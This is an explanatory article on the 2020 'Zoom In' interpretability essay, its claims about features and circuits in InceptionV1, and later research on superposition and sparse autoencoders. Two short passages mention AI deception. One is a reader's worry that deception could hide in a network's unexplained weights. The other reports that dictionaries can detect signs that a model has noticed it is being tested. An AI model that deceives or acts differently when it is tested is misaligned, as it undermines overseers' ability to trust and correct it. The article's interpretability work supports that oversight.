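# "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) and its three claims about neural networks

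## What did the essay claim, and how did it ask to be judged?

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is an essay about the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, who all worked at OpenAI, published it on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The essay belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It proposed studying a network neuron by neuron and connection by connection, while most interpretability researchers at the time wanted simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. It made three claims about what such a study would find.

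### Neurons, weights and InceptionV1

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights and adds up the products. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In the networks the essay discusses, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's output, called its activation. For example, if a neuron receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of +3 and −4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, and the neuron outputs 2. If the second weight were −7, the sum would be −1, and the neuron would output 0.

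Training sets these weights automatically. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the network's answers are mostly right. The resulting program works, but training doesn't give the engineers an explanation of how it works.

Image networks also use convolution, which means they apply the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a curve in one corner of a photograph therefore responds to the same curve in any other corner. A neuron might have a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each earlier neuron that feeds into it. People can view this grid as a small picture of where, around a given point, the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one.

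"Zoom In" takes most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. The network has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, which is few enough for a group of people to work through.

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons it connects respond to. One way to find out is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that make a neuron fire most. Another is feature visualization, which starts from an image of random noise and changes it step by step so that the chosen neuron fires more strongly. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that a photograph may contain things that merely tend to accompany whatever the neuron responds to, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because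 it made the neuron fire. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which you can start to read once you know what the variables hold.

### How the essay came about

In 2018 Olah began trying to explain individual neurons through their weights. Goh extended the work and found the first of several recurring patterns, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata then traced larger and deeper groups of neurons and studied in detail the neurons that respond to curves. Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond where fine detail borders coarse detail. Olah gave a keynote on the ideas at a 2019 workshop and wrote most of the essay's text.

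The essay opened Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short articles on single circuits or small families of features, with room for critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Distill asked readers to treat the thread as early exploratory research. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which evhub (2019) wrote after long exchanges with Olah, he had founded the journal with this kind of work in mind. In Olah's view, machine learning gave academic credit mainly to papers that beat benchmark records, and researchers who only wanted to understand existing models had trouble building a career. Olah commented that the post described his views fairly accurately, though he attributed much of the thinking to a wider circle around Distill.

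### Three claims and a precedent from biology

With one grammatical change, the claims run as follows.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

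For a layer with activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, a direction is a list of coefficients v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. The corresponding feature has the value v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ for each input image. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest 0. "Zoom In" usually studies single neurons, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a different combination of neurons may be more useful in those cases.

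This definition makes it trivially true that every layer has features. The substantive claim concerns what the essay's glossary calls meaningful features, which respond to a property that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues held that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically meaningful in this sense, based on thousands of hours of looking at them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues later complained in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network and for the property in the input that the part represents. The essay's definition covers the part. Calling that part a curve detector also makes a claim about the property, and that claim needs its own evidence.

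A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. Where the features are single neurons, the weights are those of the network. For other directions, let W be the table of weights between two adjacent layers, and let u and v be the coefficients of an earlier and a later feature. The weight between the two features is uWvᵀ, the sum of all the neuron-to-neuron weights, each multiplied by the two neurons' coefficients. The circuits studied in "Zoom In" often had fewer than a dozen features. In one, window features excite a car neuron in the upper part of its grid and wheel features excite it in the lower part, so the weights amount to a rough description of a car.

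Olah and colleagues described all three claims as deliberately speculative. They also said that the claims about features and universality, though not the one about circuits, were not wholly new, because textbook accounts already described networks as detecting a hierarchy of features and earlier experimenters had found that separately trained networks develop correlated neurons. They considered universality the least essential of the three claims. If it held in full, researchers could hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features; otherwise, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

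"Zoom In" modelled the form of its claims on three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form on their own, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. "Zoom In" concluded from this example that it is worth stating a strong version of what one believes even if it may turn out false. The rest of Schwann's theory survived his mistake, and a definite claim gives other people something to check.

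"Zoom In" offered its three claims both as statements of fact about neural networks and as advice on how to study them. It might be useful to analyse a network into features even if features are not "fundamental" in any deep sense. Williams and colleagues would keep the advice and drop the word "fundamental". Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. That is a sensible position, but it makes the essay harder to test, because a defender can always give up the factual claims and defend only the advice.

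### Interpretability as a natural science

"Zoom In" begins its case for how the work should be judged with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from "extraordinary science", in which it doesn't, either because it never had one or because a crisis has weakened it. Researchers in the second state struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought this description fitted interpretability uncomfortably well, since its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to tell a good result from a bad one.

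Interpretability researchers had borrowed their standards of evaluation from neighbouring fields. Those with a background in deep learning tended to want benchmarks, which are fixed tests that score a method's effectiveness. Researchers from human–computer interaction preferred user studies, in which people try out the explanations. Both standards measure whether a method is useful, but they don't establish whether its explanations of the network are true.

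"Zoom In" proposed adding a third standard, from natural science. Researchers would treat a network as a biologist treats an organism and make statements about that particular network that evidence could prove false. The essay suggested that few people worked this way because it is very hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a whole network. Small circuits avoid this difficulty. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. In the toy neuron above, someone who thinks that the second input holds the output down can predict that changing −4 to 0 will raise the output from 2 to 6.

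The example also shows that the description of a circuit in words can be wrong even though the arithmetic is certain. For instance, the claim that a given weight keeps a curve neuron from firing at curves of the opposite orientation has to be tested by checking how the edited neuron responds to actual images. Olah and colleagues remarked that for small enough circuits such questions become matters of mathematical reasoning, but that reasoning applies only to the numbers and can't establish whether "curve" is the right word for what the neuron detects.

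Mechanistic interpretability is the current name for research that looks for the causal mechanisms inside a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the field with the natural sciences, even though networks are man-made and purely mathematical, because its practitioners form conjectures and run experiments and seldom prove theorems. They can observe every quantity exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, and in this respect they are better off than biologists.

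This rigour comes with a narrow scope. "Zoom In" acknowledges that a true statement about a circuit reveals very little about what the whole model does. It expresses the hope that, with enough effort, people could break statements about the model down into statements about circuits, so that circuits would serve as an "epistemic foundation" for the field. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Olah said the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He called this the main downside of the approach but remained optimistic. Daniel Filan, who reviewed evhub's post about a year after it appeared, did not expect manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale. The hope also depends on the assumption that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises. Ayonrinde and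 Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture and argue that the whole project is intractable without it.

Generalizing from one network to another is also a problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that researchers do appear to want general laws, and cites the essay's hopes for universality as evidence. It is responding to the suggestion that interpretability might be a science of individual cases, like biography, whose findings would not need to carry over.

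The essay closes with the history of the microscope, which it says scientists neglected for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Some of the authors' colleagues worried that outsiders found interpretability too qualitative to be scientific. The essay answers that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and it changed the world. The comparison shows that a science can begin with people looking at things and drawing them, but it can't show that interpretability has begun that way, because it leaves out the qualitative findings that led nowhere. Schwann, for example, had a microscope and still wrongly concluded that cells form like crystals.

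### The charge of intuition

Seven months later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied far too heavily on intuition. They counted *Zoom In* among the works that base claims about neurons solely on visualization or other qualitative properties. They warned that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Their example was the saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers had replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many such maps looked nearly the same. Images optimised to activate a neuron can also mislead. If a neuron responds to random static, the computed "best" image may be a plain grey square.

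Leavitt and Morcos then graded four hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively to some feature. The worst was that such neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which nobody can refute because nobody can say what the alternative would be. The prediction that such neurons exist is a little better, although finding them does not show that the network needs them. The prediction that removing them will reduce the network's accuracy is better still. In the strong version, which uses curves as an example, removing the neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons were. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, silencing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

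The objection succeeds against the wording of the features claim, because "fundamental unit" is hard to tell apart from "foundation". The claim also allows any direction to count as a feature, which makes it even harder to refute, since it holds whatever the result of the curve experiment.

The essay's circuits are its best reply to Leavitt and Morcos. They propose that a strong hypothesis should predict how changing one stated dimension of a network's representation will change a stated dimension of its output, and a prediction about edited weights has the same form. Olah and colleagues also checked their optimised images against real photographs, which guards against the grey square. Three of their seven arguments for curve detectors came from the weights, including a version of the neurons that they built by hand. Leavitt and Morcos cite their own experiments, in which networks trained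 to avoid class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond much more to some categories of image than to others, did as well or better. Those experiments don't show whether a particular neuron detects curves.

Still, "Zoom In" did not fully meet the standard it described. It left for a later article the plan to test its account of a dog-head circuit by editing the circuit's weights. Its evidence also mostly concerned what a neuron computes, while Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether the network's performance depends on that neuron.

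Even a successful edit leaves some doubt about what the edited part does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part actually does). When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The singing broke down because the sudden silencing disturbed circuits further along. Something similar happens in language models, where later components partly make up for one that a researcher has removed. Hu and colleagues therefore want predictions about where an effect should appear, which intermediate quantities should shift and which should stay the same. Small circuits are well suited to such predictions because researchers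 can read every intermediate number. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and point out that neuroscientists too started from single selective cells before they turned to whole populations. The features claim meets this standard as a conjecture, but not as a starting assumption.

Olah and Adam Jermyn returned to the charge that this work relies on intuition in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note that Anthropic published in March 2024. They argued that in a young field a precise measurement can be less rigorous than careful inspection, because nobody yet knows whether the metric tracks the property of interest. For example, summary statistics had made one of their own training methods look promising, until they inspected the resulting features and saw that the statistics were misleading. They proposed looking for a "signal of structure"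 instead of statistical significance. By this they meant a pattern so intricate that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it, such as the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They conceded that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, and that a saliency map fails the test because its structure may come from the photograph.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter check. Several interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so the paper suggests running every analysis on such a network for comparison. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using the standard analysis. The curve weights should do well in a comparison with random weights, which are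 unlikely to form a curve and then repeat it, rotated, for each orientation. A deeper problem raised in the paper is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and a striking pattern doesn't rule that out. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights, but that something is clearly there.

Some researchers have since made falsifiability part of how they define the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if evidence could refute it. Practice is more mixed. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, applied Leavitt and Morcos's standard to mechanistic and causal work and rated its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. That is an improvement on the heat maps, but Lee and colleagues add that interventions on a feature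 often disturb several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Kuhn's description also still fits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, finds that different methods still use incompatible metrics and calls for common protocols and benchmarks.

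## Are features the basic unit of a network, and are they directions?

When "Zoom In" appeared, researchers disagreed about whether neurons have meanings at all. Some thought it almost trivial that they do, and a small literature described examples. Others thought the examples were mistakes. "Zoom In" cites several sceptical papers. One, by Robert Geirhos and others, reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV1, rely on texture more than on shape. Other papers argued that meaningful neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that people had misread what a neuron responds to. The disagreement was also hard to state precisely because people lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

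Olah and colleagues chose curves as their main test case. Nearly everyone accepted that networks have edge detectors, but many doubted that they have detectors for ears, cars or faces, and curves lie between the two. The curve detectors are neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation.

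### Seven arguments that some neurons detect curves

1. Images optimised to make these neurons fire reliably show curves, so the neurons can't merely be responding to something that tends to accompany curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that make a neuron fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that make it fire moderately contain flawed or tilted ones. This counts against a second common trigger that optimisation failed to turn up.
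3. The neurons also respond to drawn curves on various backgrounds, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. They are therefore not edge or corner detectors, and they don't need the texture of a photograph.
4. If someone gradually rotates a photograph, one neuron stops firing and its neighbour in the family starts. The neurons must be detecting the same shape at different angles, and not a miscellany of curved objects.
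5. The weights leading into the neurons spell out a way of detecting curves. Nothing in them suggests another cause of firing, though many of the smaller weights remain unexplained.
6. Later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. It would be odd for them to do so if the signal meant something else to the rest of the network.
7. The researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Their account of the mechanism is therefore at least one that works.

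Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron might still have a rare second trigger. Cammarata then looked for one in neuron 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b). Without seeing the activations, he sorted over 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But it seldom fires strongly, and in about 89% of cases it does not fire at all. Its weak activations often came from images where he had seen no curve.

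To allow for this, Cammarata and his co-workers estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output, which gives strong activations more weight. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. They attributed the rest to noise and to curves that Cammarata had missed, since he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images. They had some evidence that he had missed curves. When they visualised which earlier neurons had driven 3b:379, a faint curve often appeared in an image he had labelled as having none. Still, the labels are a weaker test of the neuron if its own activity can be used to correct them.

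Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. Some of them drove 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average activation, and its response to an angle grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The neuron also proved fragile in the same experiment, since barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius moved its activation by several standard deviations. The essay's definition allows a meaningful feature to be noisy, so 3b:379 qualifies, but its activation would be a poor measure of curves.

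A neuron can be hard to label even when its responses are clear. Neuron 4a:406, one layer later, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, except for puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues argued against using optimised images as evidence. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including one that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during optimisation. Visualising a neuron that responded to feathers in photographs could then produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that in the first two thirds of the unaltered network's layers, the activations for an image optimised for a category such as "cat" were about as different from those for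 cat photographs as the activations for photographs of another category were. They proved that knowing which inputs maximise and minimise an unknown function reveals almost nothing about its values elsewhere.

This weakens the first of the seven arguments, because an optimised image shows that curves can make a neuron fire, but not what usually makes it fire. It does only limited damage to the overall case for curve detectors. The test on the unaltered network used neurons in the last layer, where the signal has passed through many more steps than in mixed3b. The proof applies to someone who knows little else about the function, whereas three of the arguments rest on the weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images for exploration and always combining them with real photographs, as the essay did.

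### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and "Zoom In" called these neurons polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to activate the unit show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle property that they share.

Neurons with several meanings make weights much harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings. There are 25 possible connections between their meanings, but the network has only one weight for all of them. If the first neuron detects both wheels and cat legs, and the second detects cars among other things, the weight between them might be positive because wheels are evidence for cars. But the same weight would also connect cat legs to everything else the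 second neuron detects.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why these neurons form. Layer mixed4c contains the clean car detector described earlier, which detects windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a car neuron as one would expect. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so it did not mix them with dogs because the two were hard to tell apart. Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing must be useful. They proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks, and called it superposition. They inferred this saving from the example and did not compare the network with one that keeps cars separate.

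A small example shows how superposition can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which for simplicity may take negative values, and must store three features. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a feature, the network adds its direction, multiplied by the feature's size, to the activations. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's coefficients and adds up the products. If only the first feature is active, with size 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0. The network has recovered the feature exactly, although it has only two neurons for three features.

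If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After ReLU, both active features come out at half their true size. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, as cars and dogs rarely do in ImageNet photographs. It also works better in larger layers. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features in such directions interfere very little.

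### From neurons to learned dictionaries

*Zoom In* suggested that researchers might deal with polysemantic neurons by "unfolding" a trained network, so that each such neuron became several pure features, or by training networks that never became polysemantic. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues used toy models to develop superposition into a general hypothesis. In restating that hypothesis, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer's activations as a sum of many more features than the layer has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature is active only occasionally and has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others.

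If that is right, a program might be able to work out the directions from the activations alone. From 2023 onwards, researchers tried this on language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction for the current input. The dictionary of directions is usually much larger than the layer. In the simplest version, training penalises both the error of the approximation and the sum of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so each input gets a short description. Applied to the two-neuron example, a successful sparse autoencoder would find the three directions and describe most inputs with a single number.

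In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the network that *Zoom In* had studied. The curve neurons in layer mixed3b don't cover all orientations evenly, and "double curve" neurons partly fill the gaps by responding to two very different orientations at once. Gorton's dictionary contained curve detectors for several of the missing orientations. It also split a double-curve neuron into three features: one for each of the two curves and a leftover that still responded to both. When she increased the penalty on the f's, the leftover shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

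These results support the essay's decision to define features as directions, because some clean curve detectors can't be found by looking at individual neurons. Gorton called the paper a very early report, and it relies on examples rather than a systematic survey. She had also assumed that each feature would stay within one of the parallel branches in InceptionV1's layers, but later found many that spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features that spread across layers, and concludes that much more work is needed on the network as a whole.

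So meaningful directions exist, but the phrase "fundamental unit" suggests more. It could mean that these directions account for everything a layer represents, or that they form a single correct list of basic parts that any good method should find. Most of the evidence since 2024 concerns these stronger claims and comes from language models.

### Do single directions account for everything?

In the essay, a feature is one number. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need at least two numbers. They call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift of its axes, it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might vary independently and so count as two features. The researchers grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and tested whether the groups could be split in either way.

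The groups that resisted included circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at about (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Describing the circle takes both coordinates. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second.

The models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In a layer's activations for the word "Monday", they moved the position on the circle to a different day and set everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations for that word. Defenders of the essay can still describe a circle using directions, because it lies in a plane and two directions define a plane. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear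 in this sense. But neither direction has a meaning of its own, so the meaningful unit is the plane. It is unclear how common such units are. Their search found few interpretable ones, and they couldn't tell whether others are rare or just hard to find.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complex case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. A single direction predicts this count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, mostly within six dimensions. When the researchers moved the activations to another point on this curve, the model broke its lines in different places.

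A dictionary describes the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues, who include Olah, compare these features to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which divide up orientations in a similar way. One could equally treat the whole family of curve detectors as the unit, with orientation as its single circular variable. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent in such cases, but warn that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one simple object into many pieces. The geometric description avoids this, but researchers need to know which variable to look for, and for most concepts they don't.

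A smooth shape in the activations can also wrongly suggest that a model represents a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activations slightly towards Monday on the circle of weekdays, as though the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved them about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. In ordinary web text, after correcting for the effect of the preceding words, Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters with little between them.

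The circle is therefore better understood as seven separate states arranged in a ring than as a continuous loop. This doesn't refute the two-dimensional feature that Engels and colleagues describe, because the definition they use doesn't require continuity. Gupta and colleagues point out that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Is there a single correct list?

A chemical sample contains the same elements however a chemist analyses it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of the units in dictionaries. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

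Small dictionaries were incomplete. A dictionary with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that one half its size lacked. Larger dictionaries filled such gaps but also contained compounds, because training penalises active features. For example, a small dictionary with entries for three colours and three shapes needs two active features to describe a blue square. A larger one with an entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one, so its description is sparser even though its entries are less basic. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They were unsure whether canonical units exist.

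Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries whose training differed only in the random numbers it started from. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear meaning may not appear in another run. An older type of sparse autoencoder and smaller dictionaries both gave more consistent results.

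Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features came back either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often about surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Although they didn't recur individually, together they occupied much the same region of the layer's activations in every run. Different runs apparently divided that region along different axes.

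When sparse autoencoders produce different dictionaries of features, the cause may as easily be a faulty tool as a network without basic units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that a correct list of features existed. In their more realistic test, three of four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

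The same paper gives reason to doubt the optimistic reading of good test scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders on real language models with versions that had part of the dictionary fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on how precisely the features could be used to edit information stored in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

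Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, although they haven't settled the question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as signs of distress or signs that a model has noticed it is being tested. It also calls many of the features "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. In one experiment, researchers trained a dictionary on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the active features in the usual dictionary were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while those in the new one were about incorrect answers to puzzles. The mistake showed up only in the new dictionary, which is consistent with Leask and colleagues' recommendation to choose a dictionary to suit the task.

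## Can an algorithm be read from a network's weights?

Even a good list of features doesn't show how a network computes them. "Zoom In" studied this computation through circuits, which are graphs with features as nodes and weights as edges. A small numerical example shows how to calculate the weight between two features with the formula uWvᵀ.

Suppose two layers have two neurons each. The first neuron in the earlier layer has weights of 2 and −1 to the two neurons in the later layer, and the second has weights of 1 and 3. If the earlier feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature is the first neuron, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. In a convolutional network, the weights differ for each relative position, so an edge has a grid of such numbers.

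### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler "early" curve detectors. The weights from an early detector to a full detector of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid. "Zoom In" shows that the large positive weights in this grid trace the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. At each point along the arc, a small curve that runs in the same direction excites the full detector. The paper calls this a search for "tangent curves". Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector all along the same arc.

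Here is an invented grid for a neuron that detects arches (∩). It holds the weights from early arch detectors.

```
 0    2    3    2    0
 2    0   −1    0    2
 0   −1   −1   −1    0
 0    0    0    0    0
 0    0    0    0    0
```

If the image contains a matching arch, the early arch detectors output 1 at the five positions with positive weights, so the sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 and the neuron fires strongly. If the arch sits one row lower, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, but the copy of the neuron one row down outputs 11. A straight line along the top row might make the early arch detectors output only 0.3, which gives a weak response of 0.3 × (2 + 3 + 2) = 2.1.

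For a cup (∪), a second grid gives the weights from early cup detectors. It has the same arc as the first grid, with the signs reversed. If the bottom of the cup runs through the three middle positions of the top row, the sum is −2 − 3 − 2 = −7, and the neuron does not fire.

The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full curve detector. Convolution makes a network repeat its weights at every position but not at every angle, so the network learned this symmetry in training. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant. The symmetry saves researchers a lot of work, because once they understand one of the ten curve detectors, they roughly understand the other nine. The same is true of many of the neurons that feed them.

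### What the diagrams leave out

The grids simplify the network. InceptionV1 first reduces the earlier layer to a smaller set of neurons, then applies the 5 × 5 weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of these two steps together, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

Multiplying weights across layers ignores the ReLU between them. This usually does little harm, but *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where it is misleading. Suppose fine texture excites neuron A with a weight of +1 and inhibits its mirror image, neuron B, with a weight of −1, and a boundary detector adds A and B. Multiplying the weights along each route gives +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so fine texture appears to have no effect. In the real network, A outputs 1, ReLU sets B to zero, and the boundary detector fires.

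The other simplification is that the diagrams show only the largest weights. Each neuron also has too many small weights to inspect, and Voss and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much these mattered. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader worried that researchers might learn to explain 95% of a network's weights and miss something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. Another proposed testing how much the remainder matters by rebuilding the network from the explained part alone and measuring how much worse it performs.

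### Dog heads and recurring motifs

The curve circuit spans two layers, while another circuit in the essay spans four and recognises dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the features in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons are excited by both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

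The grids of weights fit this account in detail. For example, head features excite a feature for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. The network could have used a much simpler method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more precise solution. They also noted more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, so the diagram is incomplete. But when they removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the account predicts.

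Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases". They considered it a motif, a term biologists use for a pattern that recurs in networks of genes or neurons. Equivariance is another motif. They thought motifs might matter more in the long run than individual circuits, because understanding a motif helps wherever it appears.

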